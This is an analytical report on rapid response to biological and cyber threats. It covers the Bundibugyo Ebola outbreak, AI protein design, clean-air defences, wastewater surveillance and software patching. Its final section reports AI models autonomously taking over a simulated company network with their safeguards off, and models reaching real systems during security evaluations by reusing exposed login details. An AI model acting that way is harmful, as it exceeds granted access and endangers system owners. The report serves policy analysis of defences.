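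Confirmed cases grew more than tenfold between 6 June and 24 August, doubling about every 23 days. Part of that rise may reflect better testing. If actual cases were growing at a similar rate in the spring, finding the outbreak 23 days sooner would have halved the number health workers faced at the start.

Some of the later delay was scientific, because developers had to make new vaccines, test them in animals and humans, and wait for immune responses. But Ervebo, which needed no design, new factory process or first safety trial, still entered efficacy testing only about six weeks before Oxford's vaccine. In mid-October CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) described a trial that was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval. The time needed to organise a trial during an epidemic therefore mattered at least as much as the time needed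 to invent a vaccine, and AI design tools do little to make trials quicker to organise.

The scientific delay also had a financial cause. Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007, but it had caused only two outbreaks, so they concentrated on Zaire. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* discusses the problem that a vaccine against a rare disease in poor countries has few paying customers. If someone had paid for Phase 1 trials before 2026, an efficacy trial could have started with a purpose-built vaccine. Press Portal's *CEPI Says Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccines Could Be Trial-Ready in Months* (2026) reported that one candidate, from the non-profit IAVI, had improved survival in animals by early June. Nobody had yet settled who would run its human trials.

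Money remained short during the epidemic. In August, Lurie and Kelland put the gap in CEPI's emergency programme at $128 million and warned that late-stage trials would suffer. It is hard to say how many days the shortage delayed the response. Because of it, some health workers went on strike over unpaid wages, and others lacked protective equipment.

Conflict and mistrust slowed every task. Rebel groups threatened health teams, displaced families were hard to follow, and false rumours spread that Ebola wasn't real. In August, 60 to 70 per cent of new cases were people whom health workers had not been monitoring as contacts of a known patient. According to WHO, 335 of the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and early November happened outside treatment centres. By early December, teams were following up 79 to 84 per cent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent.

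These failures would limit even an excellent vaccine. Tumaini uses ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate the contacts of each confirmed patient. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine, or nearly 50 for every confirmed case so far. That should be plenty for a ring strategy, but health workers can't vaccinate contacts they haven't found. Manufacturing before the efficacy results was a gamble that could save months, but it doesn't speed up the slower work of tracing people and earning their trust.

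Uganda's experience shows that isolation and contact tracing can end a small outbreak before a vaccine is available. Uganda had 19 confirmed cases of the same disease by 6 June, also without an approved vaccine, and was officially free of Ebola by the time the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat published *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast*. It had far fewer cases than the DRC, so the comparison doesn't show which country's health service performed better.

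Even in the DRC, the epidemic stopped accelerating without a vaccine. From late August to early December, the country averaged about 480 new confirmed cases a week, with little change. At that rate, getting a perfect vaccine to everyone a week sooner would prevent about 480 cases and 240 deaths. Each week saved in the spring, when cases were still multiplying, would probably have prevented more cases and deaths in the long run.

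Even if the trial succeeds, several obstacles will remain. In *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026), CEPI asks governments and other partners to settle regulatory approval and legal liability, plan for manufacturing and delivery, and keep working with local communities while the trial continues. It also asks for trials to include groups that early studies often leave out. Including children is urgent because WHO found many deaths among the very young outside treatment centres.

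### Drugs and AI-designed proteins

A drug that doctors already use for something else can save lives much sooner than a new one. In March 2020 British researchers began giving COVID-19 patients dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, in a large randomised trial. Three months later they announced that it reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The drug was already in hospitals around the world, so doctors could start using it immediately.

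New drugs take longer, though antibodies have been fairly quick. Antibodies are proteins that attach to a pathogen and can stop it from infecting cells. The drug company Eli Lilly began human trials of a COVID-19 antibody on 1 June 2020, after researchers found it in the blood of a recovered patient. American regulators authorised it on 9 November. They withdrew the authorisation the following April because new variants were resistant to it.

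AI might help developers find such antibodies sooner, or redesign them when a virus changes. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins that its general-purpose models had helped to design. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences (the chains of building blocks that fold into those shapes) and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target. The specialised design model RFdiffusion had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two studies did not test the models side by side, so the difference in success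 rates is weak evidence of which model is better.

In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. They produced 182 new versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 70 per cent of these versions attached to the target. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five medical antibodies, 66 per cent still attached.

These are impressive results for models not built specifically for biology. With a success rate of about one in nine, a laboratory needs to test only a few dozen designs for a good chance of finding one that binds, if the next target is no harder than these. But success varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. All five targets were human proteins, not parts of a pathogen. The redesigned antibodies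 still bound their original target, which is easier than binding to a virus that has changed.

Binding is also only the start of drug development. A protein that binds to a virus may fail to stop it, bind to healthy tissue as well, or break down before it can help. OpenAI left tests of specificity, stability and biological activity for later. After those tests, developers would need to show that the protein works in animals, manufacture it to medical standards and run human trials. Eli Lilly's antibody took more than five months to get from its first human dose to authorisation, and a better starting design would have saved little of that time.

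Other recent work is further from clinical use. *InstructPro2* (2026) describes a model that proposes the binding parts of antibodies from a description in plain language. One of its prompts describes a previously discovered antibody that blocks the COVID-19 virus from attaching to human cells. The *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design* (2026) produces ten candidates for each target and evaluates them with computed scores, such as their similarity to natural antibodies and another AI model's confidence that they will bind. Such scores help a laboratory decide which candidates to make first, but it still has to test whether they work.

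The main hope for treating Bundibugyo was a conventional treatment, though the virus would have been a good opportunity for an AI-designed one. In SciDev.Net's *Q&A*, Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the DRC's leading Ebola scientist, described work on an antibody against the virus.

### What an engineered pathogen could change

The Bundibugyo outbreak began in one region, and Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, so health workers can trace many of the people at risk. An attacker might release a pathogen in several cities at once, or choose one that spreads through the air. A country might then need doses for everyone instead of just for rings of contacts around known cases.

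Existing tests might miss an engineered pathogen, just as the usual Ebola test missed Bundibugyo. Sequencing can identify an unfamiliar organism without a dedicated test, but only if a doctor or a monitoring programme sends a sample. Existing vaccines and drugs might also fail. Developers would then have less prior research to draw on, and AI design tools would be more valuable than they were for COVID-19. If the attackers could make a second pathogen, a vaccine that worked against the first might not protect against the second.

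No one can run a human efficacy trial against a disease that doesn't yet exist. The best available preparation is to develop vaccines against natural members of each important virus family and hope that developers can adapt them to a new threat. The scorecard for the 100 Days Mission follows this approach by including at least one virus from each family that WHO considers a priority. The approach offers less protection against a pathogen that differs greatly from its relatives.

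Some differences would favour the defenders. A wealthy country has more laboratories and hospitals than eastern Congo, and its health workers don't usually face rebel attacks. The armed forces could help move supplies. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) summarises proposals for military and health agencies to plan their logistics and testing together before a natural or engineered threat appears. If the police arrested the attackers, they might also find samples or notes that would help scientists identify the agent.

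A late tip could give developers the same information before the release. If an attack comes without warning, developers lose time at the start of the process that AI design and fast manufacturing can't recover.

If a pathogen spreads quickly, even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late if it were the only defence. If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which is about a millionfold increase. An outbreak that began with 100 cases would infect a large share of a country before the first authorised dose. If cases doubled every ten days instead, the outbreak would grow to about 100,000 cases, and a vaccine could still protect most people. Respirators and air disinfection could help slow the spread until a vaccine is ready.

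## Which defences work against an unknown pathogen?

Pathogen-agnostic defences such as respirators, clean indoor air and germ-killing light could slow an epidemic until a vaccine is ready. They act on airborne particles, whichever pathogen the particles carry, so they don't have to be designed for each pathogen and can be in place before an attack. They perform very well in laboratories, but the best trials in real buildings have found small effects or none.

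### How slowing the spread prevents infections

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 3, one case leads to three new infections, those three lead to nine, and the tenth generation has 3^10, or about 59,000, new infections. If a defence halves the reproduction number to 1.5, the tenth generation has only about 58. By then, the epidemic has infected about 89,000 people in total without the defence and 171 with it.

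When the reproduction number is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If the number starts at 3, transmission must fall by more than two-thirds to get there. One measure may not be enough, but two that each independently halve transmission would lower the number to 0.75.

These calculations assume that a measure works wherever people infect one another. Suppose clean air halves transmission in schools and offices, but half of all infections happen at home. The reproduction number then falls only from 3 to 2.25, and the tenth generation has about 3,300 infections.

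For a single person in a room, epidemiologists often use the Wells–Riley model:

risk of infection = 1 − e^(−d)

where d is the number of infectious doses the person inhales. One dose gives a 63 per cent chance of infection. A respirator reduces d by filtering what the wearer breathes, while ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light reduce it by removing or killing pathogens in the room.

### The four pillars

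*The Four Pillars*, a strategy from Andrew Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known plan built on such measures. It starts from the fact that preparing a drug or vaccine for every threat in advance is difficult. But any pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which gives people a chance to detect it.

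*The Four Pillars* proposes personal protective equipment, "biohardening" (making buildings resistant to pathogens), detection, and rapid medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the fourth is ready. The paper estimates that a concerted effort could achieve widespread protection under those three by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Snyder-Beattie's team, which designed the strategy, thinks it could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. No trial could test that estimate directly.

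*Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), written for the training organisation BlueDot Impact, divides the field into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. The scheme draws on the four pillars and on Kevin Esvelt's earlier paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, in which "delay" covers measures such as DNA screening that slow the spread of the ability to cause a pandemic. It therefore adds prevention to the pillars. "Withstand" corresponds roughly to protective equipment and biohardening, and "combat" to vaccines and drugs.

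Scharfman and Strahle also argue for starting early, because AI models and biological design tools may improve as quickly as computing does, but factories, filters and stockpiles won't.

### Reusable respirators

A respirator seals against the face so that the wearer breathes in through a filter. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means it keeps out 99 per cent of them. *The Four Pillars* compares five kinds of equipment.

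| Equipment | Approximate protection factor | Price each | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Respirator with a powered fan | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

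The plan favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with replaceable filters. They cost no more per day than disposable N95s and protect much better. People can use one for six months without changing the filters, and it lasts more than ten years in storage.

The Wells–Riley model gives an estimate of how long such a mask might protect a worker. A worker who would inhale one infectious dose per shift without protection has a 63 per cent risk of infection each shift. A protection factor of 100 reduces that risk to 1 per cent, but after 100 shifts the worker has inhaled a full dose and the cumulative risk is 63 per cent. With a factor of 1,000, the cumulative risk after 100 shifts would be under 10 per cent.

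If the infected person also wears a respirator that filters exhaled as well as inhaled air, the two protection factors multiply. Two respirators with a factor of 100 each then reduce exposure 10,000-fold, which the plan suggests might stop person-to-person transmission through the air. But many reusable respirators have a valve that releases unfiltered breath. Governments that want to stop transmission, and not only protect the wearer, would have to buy models without a valve or cover the valve with a filter.

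Evidence on protective equipment is mixed. In early 2020 Chinese hospitals sent 420 doctors and nurses to Wuhan for six to eight weeks. These staff treated COVID-19 patients in full protective equipment, including suits and goggles, and none tested positive afterwards. However, there was no comparison group, and the staff were trained and had strong reasons to be careful. In ResPECT, an American trial published in 2019, about 2,400 health workers wore either N95 respirators or surgical masks when they were close to patients with respiratory illness. Influenza was about as common with N95s (8.2 per cent per season) as with surgical masks (7.2 per cent), but the workers could have caught it from colleagues or at home, when they were wearing neither. The filters themselves work well, so the main uncertainty is how consistently people would wear respirators.

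Limited manufacturing capacity is a strong argument for buying reusable respirators in advance. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 3M doubled its worldwide output of disposable respirators to nearly 100 million a month. Forty million workers using one a day would need 1.2 billion a month, whereas 40 million reusable respirators would cover them for the first six months. *The Four Pillars* doesn't estimate how quickly factories could make reusable ones in an emergency, so a government would be unwise to count on buying them after an attack.

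### Keeping essential workers at work

Most people could stay at home during a sufficiently deadly outbreak, but some would still have to run the power stations, waterworks and hospitals. *The Four Pillars* cites studies suggesting that the United States would need to protect between 12 and 45 million workers to keep its infrastructure from collapsing. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion.

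The plan's actual target is cheaper, at 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, so a large buyer might pay under $17, but at $50 each the stockpile would cost $1.5 billion. Thirty million would also leave a third of the workers without one if the highest estimate of their number is right.

The plan is for workers to have their respirators within 24 hours. That would be hard from a few central warehouses, since lorries would have to reach thousands of workplaces during a panic. Employers could keep the respirators on site instead, though someone would have to check that they were still there and that workers knew how to fit them.

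Workers also have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need places where the air is safe. For a disease that spreads only between people, isolation and distance may be enough. If the pathogen also persisted in soil or dust, as mirror bacteria might, workers would need filtered buildings too.

The evidence for this part of the plan concerns individual wearers. No country has tried to keep its essential services going with nearly everyone else at home and millions of workers in respirators. In 2020 most services continued with much less protection, but COVID-19 killed a small proportion of those it infected. People might refuse to work during an epidemic that killed half the people it infected, even if they had good respirators.

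### Ventilation and filtration

Ventilation replaces indoor air with air from outside, and a filter cleans the air already in the room. Engineers measure both in air changes per hour, the volume of clean air supplied each hour divided by the volume of the room. If the air mixes evenly, raising the rate from one to five cuts the concentration of lingering particles to about a fifth. In the Wells–Riley model, this lowers the risk of infection from 63 to 18 per cent for someone who would otherwise have inhaled one infectious dose. Two people talking face to face gain less, because particles can travel from one to the other before ventilation or filtration removes them.

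The largest recent trial found no clear benefit from portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned English care homes to use the filters or to continue as usual. The main analysis covered 1,158 residents in 91 homes. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms had an average of 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, against 1.04 for the others. After adjustment, the infection rate was 8 per cent lower with filters, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 36 per cent reduction to a 33 per cent increase.

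In CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, several air scientists said the trial had not tested the filters fairly. Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech independently calculated that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends five. Staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise, and some residents switched the filters off. Hay and colleagues counted a resident as compliant if the filter was in use at a fifth or more of the checks. Hay replied that the trial shows what filters are likely to achieve in ordinary care homes, with the usual difficulties.

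The filters' small size probably doesn't explain the whole result. In a room that already has one air change an hour, adding one or two more should reduce lingering particles by half to two-thirds, provided the filter is running. It seems likely that many filters were off for much of the time, or that residents caught many of their infections at close range. The trial is good evidence against handing out filters without checking that they are suitable and running, but much weaker evidence about how well-chosen filters would perform at full power in an emergency.

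A portable HEPA filter typically costs a few hundred dollars. Factories already make large numbers of them for household use, though a sudden worldwide surge in demand would probably exhaust supplies. Improving the ventilation of a whole building costs much more. The US government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026).

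*The Four Pillars* also considers what people could do at short notice. Households might make filters from insulation and use furnace fans to blow air through them. Another idea is to release triethylene glycol vapour, which seems to kill airborne pathogens and to be safe to breathe. American factories already make enough each year to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously. The plan recommends more research on both ideas, with the goal of producing a guide that would let a randomly chosen group of people refit a building within two weeks and reduce pathogens from outside by a factor of at least 1,000.

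### Ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light kills or disables microbes, but the conventional germicidal kind can also injure eyes and skin. Installers therefore usually shine it across the top of a room or enclose it in a unit that draws air through. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and barely penetrates living tissue. Far-UVC lamps can therefore treat the air around people, including some of the air passing between two people talking.

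*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites one laboratory experiment in which far-UVC removed live airborne bacteria as fast as 35 to 184 air changes an hour would. Another, in an occupied space, found the equivalent of 1,480 air changes an hour for a virus. The lowest of these figures is seven times the ventilation rate the CDC recommends.

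Kristensen and colleagues tested lamps in Danish care homes for six months. One home had them only in its common rooms, a second had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, residents of the first home had 88 per cent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than residents of the homes without lamps. In the home with more lamps, the reduction was only 31 per cent, and chance could easily explain it.

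More lamps should not have produced a smaller effect, so something other than the light probably explains much of the difference. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the apparently successful home but weekly in the other home with lamps. The count also included urinary infections, many of which come from bacteria that people already carry. UV Medico, the company that made the lamps, is among the affiliations listed on the paper. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and want a randomised trial. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of such a trial in care homes.

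There is better evidence on conventional ultraviolet units. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in four Australian care homes. The researchers divided the homes' shared spaces into matched zones and switched units on and off in alternating six-week periods. They recorded 227 infections with the units on and 248 with them off, but the estimated reduction of 9 per cent was not statistically significant. After the pandemic forced them to lengthen the trial, they added a second analysis, which found a statistically significant 12 per cent reduction in infections per week. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for another randomised trial, in French nursing homes.

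Even a 9 per cent reduction could matter in an epidemic. If it were real and applied everywhere that people infect one another, it would lower a reproduction number of 3 to 2.73, and the tenth generation would have about 23,000 new infections instead of 59,000. But the units covered only shared spaces in care homes, so nobody knows whether a whole society could achieve the same reduction.

Far-UVC lamps generally cost hundreds of dollars or more, and a building needs many of them. The Danish home with lamps in bedrooms used 96 for 89 residents. At an assumed price of $500 each, that is about $540 per resident before installation. The lamps are still a specialised product, so a country that waited for an attack would probably find few to buy. The lamps can also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. In early measurements in the Danish homes, ozone levels were too low for the instrument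 to detect, and the researchers planned to report fuller measurements separately.

### Finding a new pathogen in wastewater

Few people will put on a respirator until someone notices a new disease. Most wastewater monitoring uses targeted tests, which can find only the pathogens they were designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle reveal a virus that nobody has seen before.

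The largest American network of this kind is CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the population. The network detected H5N1 bird flu during the first outbreaks in dairy cattle, as well as West Nile virus and measles. A partner laboratory reports in Lungfish's *2025 annual report* (2026) that it found measles in wastewater from two states before public health authorities knew of any cases there. These viruses were all known, so the network has yet to be tested against an unknown pathogen, the threat for which it is most needed.

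Human viruses are hard to detect in sewage because they are so rare there. They make up only about one in 10,000 of CASPER's sequences, and most of the rest come from bacteria. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined data from earlier sampling projects with local infection rates to estimate what detection would cost. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its sequences had been found. The ranges below reflect differences between the projects.

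| Virus and method | Yearly cost per site to detect it before 1% of people have been infected | Before 0.01% have been infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, a gut virus; reading everything | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus; reading everything | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus; concentrating known respiratory viruses first | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

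In a city of one million, 1 per cent is 10,000 people and 0.01 per cent is 100. Concentrating known viruses makes detection far cheaper, but it may reduce the chance of finding an unfamiliar pathogen, such as an engineered one.

*Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that when one person in 1,000 has COVID-19, finding the virus in a sample of city wastewater takes about $1,000 of sequencing. Weekly sampling would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $78 million for 1,500 sites, excluding staff and other laboratory work. At that point, 1,000 people in a city of one million would already be infected. If cases doubled every five days, and the wait for the next sample plus its analysis took two weeks, the number would reach about 7,000 by the time the result came.

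Aircraft wastewater could be cheaper to search than city sewage. At Boston's airport, McLaren's team found that human viruses made up about 13 times as large a share of the genetic material as in city sewage, which would cut the cost per sample from $1,000 to about $75. The analysis covered only four days of samples from one airport. An aircraft sample also contains waste from far fewer people than a city sample, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection.

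*The Four Pillars* aims to detect any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it when about 0.1 per cent of people, or roughly eight million, have been infected. The plan estimates that a first version would cost less than $100 million a year. IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic system. The Center for Health Security (2026) at Johns Hopkins reports that past federal spending of about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance supported some 1,500 sites covering 45 per cent of Americans, and it wants the government to restore that funding.

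Doctors may notice an illness with obvious symptoms long before it reaches 0.1 per cent of the population. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways to find a new disease in a deployed military population. Sequencing could start after a rise in symptoms, start after signals from wearable sensors, or run continuously on environmental samples. Continuous sequencing was fastest for a disease like COVID-19, but its advantage shrank if the disease spread very easily, made people infectious quickly or caused symptoms in most of those infected.

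Warning times also vary in real data. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus* reports that targeted wastewater tests in Marseille gave five days' notice of rises in COVID-19 diagnoses and nine or ten days' notice for influenza. For respiratory syncytial virus, which often puts young children in hospital, diagnoses rose before the wastewater signal. Even five days' notice is useful, but wastewater sequencing helps most against infections that spread unnoticed for a long time.

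Wastewater monitoring also helps only where someone is sampling. CASPER could detect an outbreak that began outside its 27 sites only after it reached one of them, and many places, including much of eastern Congo, have few sewers to sample. Sequencing samples from patients could fill some of the gaps. *Global solidarity in genomic surveillance improves early detection* (2026) used simulated epidemics to estimate the effect of every country sequencing at least two respiratory virus samples per million people per week. It estimated that the world would detect a new virus or variant weeks to months sooner than with the amount of sequencing done during the COVID-19 years.

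Analysts have to deal with false alarms too. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* describes software that searches wastewater data for signs of genetic engineering. The software raised 14 alerts from 35 billion pairs of sequences. Thirteen were easy to dismiss, and the other was a known laboratory sequence derived from HIV. At that rate, CASPER's two years of data would produce about 480 alerts, or fewer than one a day, which a small team could check.

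### Compliance, other routes and ageing stockpiles

Many people may not wear respirators. *The Four Pillars* reasonably assumes that they would if infection meant certain death, but a pathogen that killed one person in 50 could cause an enormous disaster without frightening everyone into wearing a tight rubber mask. Suppose the reproduction number is 3 and people mix at random. If half of them always wear perfect respirators and the rest never do, the number falls to 1.5 and the disease keeps spreading. More than two-thirds would have to wear them to end the outbreak. Essential workers still benefit if the public refuses, because a good respirator protects its wearer whatever others do.

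Filters and lamps require less cooperation from people, but people can still turn them off. The Danish researchers found some lamps unplugged, and one English care home resident went round switching off filters to save electricity. Equipment built into ceilings and ventilation ducts would be harder to turn off.

Clean air does little against Ebola and nothing against diseases carried by mosquitoes, because these don't spread mainly through the air. *The Four Pillars* argues that the lungs are nevertheless the body's weakest point. People can boil water, cook food and cover their skin, but they can't stop breathing for long. Rich countries have largely controlled diseases that spread through water but still suffer respiratory pandemics. An attacker who wanted to infect as many people as possible would probably reach the same conclusion, so it makes sense to protect the air first. Health workers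 would still need gloves, gowns and isolation rooms for pathogens that spread in other ways.

Stockpiles decay, and governments neglect them. Some of the masks that American states received from the national stockpile in 2020 had expired years earlier, and their elastic had rotted. Reusable respirators last longer, but a country that stored 40 million and replaced each after ten years would have to buy four million a year, which would cost $200 million annually if the price stayed at $50 each. Hospitals and factories could use the older respirators for everyday work before they expired, which would recover some of the money and give more people practice in wearing them.

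## Can software flaws be fixed before attackers use them?

A software developer can send a finished repair to the whole world in minutes, whereas factories have to make a vaccine dose by dose. The delays come before that, while someone finds the flaw and writes the repair, and afterwards, while millions of organisations install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, for attackers as well as defenders, but has so far done less to speed up installation.

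### From discovery to installation

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the developers never intended, such as run code on somebody else's server. It may go unnoticed for years. A researcher who finds one usually reports it privately to the developers, who check that the flaw is real, write a patch, test that the patch breaks nothing else, and release it with a public notice. Researchers commonly give developers about 90 days to do this before publishing the flaw themselves. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the patch, which may mean restarting a machine that a hospital or factory needs.

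Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if attackers find it before the developers know of it, because the developers have had no days to fix it. If the developers find the flaw first and release a patch, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers can compare the new version with the old one to learn where the flaw was, so anyone who hasn't installed the patch is in more danger than before its release.

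Installing a patch is a form of hardening if it happens before an attack, and rapid response if attacks have already begun. A patch installed after attacks begin may come too late for some users, because it fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

### How long attackers and defenders take

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released.

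That figure covers only exploited flaws, and a few that spies used quietly for months could pull the average below zero. VulnCheck, another security company, looked at flaws whose exploitation first became known in 2025. Attacks had begun on or before the day the flaw was publicly listed in about 29 per cent of cases, so defenders had at least some time to act in the other 71 per cent.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in their systems that were on a list of flaws known to be under attack. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, presumably counting only the flaws that were fixed. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of the breaches Verizon studied, so even perfect patching would leave most of the other routes open.

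CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of software flaws that attackers have exploited. It added 245 flaws in 2025, while developers and researchers published about 48,000, roughly 200 for every one that CISA added. An organisation could therefore patch far less if it knew which flaws attackers would choose, but CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. Federal agencies generally had three weeks to fix a flaw after CISA listed it.

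Mandiant measures the time until the first victim anywhere is attacked, which may be a single embassy, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has repaired all its copies of the program. Most organisations face the greatest danger somewhere between those two points, when criminals begin attacking every vulnerable machine they can find. Subtracting Mandiant's figure from Verizon's therefore does not give the length of the period of danger.

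An invented example shows how exposure depends on both patching speed and attack timing. Suppose defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days. If mass attacks start five days after the patch is released, 89 per cent of the computers are still exposed. If defenders instead patch half of the remainder every three days, only 31 per cent are exposed on day five. But if attacks start after one day, 79 per cent are exposed even at this faster rate. To protect nine computers in ten by the end of that first day, defenders would have to patch half of the remainder every seven hours.

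### AI in the hands of attackers

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the strongest test result on AI's ability to attack. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It imitates a company with fairly strong security, and its designers did not plant a way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April the institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier range, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network.

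Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start and, most importantly, nobody was defending the network. A real company may have people and software that watch for odd behaviour and can cut off an intruder partway through. The test therefore measured how well the network's hardening held up by itself, not how often an alert security team would have stopped the attack.

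Still, the quickest run took only five hours. If a company's security staff work eight hours a day on weekdays, about 60 per cent of five-hour intrusions that start at random times would end before anyone came to work. An attacker who started on Friday evening could be almost sure of finishing in time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours.

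The attacks the NCSC has seen so far are less sophisticated. In November it described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attackers combined hacking software written for security testers with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, so organisations that neglect basic precautions have less room for error.

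Some of those precautions don't involve patches. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) notes that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### AI in the hands of defenders

The American defence research agency DARPA ran the best-documented test of automated repair, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs. Between them, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

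At that price, a volunteer project could afford regular checks. But the competing teams knew there were flaws to find, and even after a patch passes the competition's tests, the program's maintainers still have to accept it and users still have to receive it.

Project Glasswing found flaws faster than developers fixed them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave large technology companies and some open-source developers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. At the launch, developers had patched less than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. The share is low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old.

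Patching has picked up since then. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The Linux figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the kernel's developers give a security number to almost any bug that could conceivably matter.

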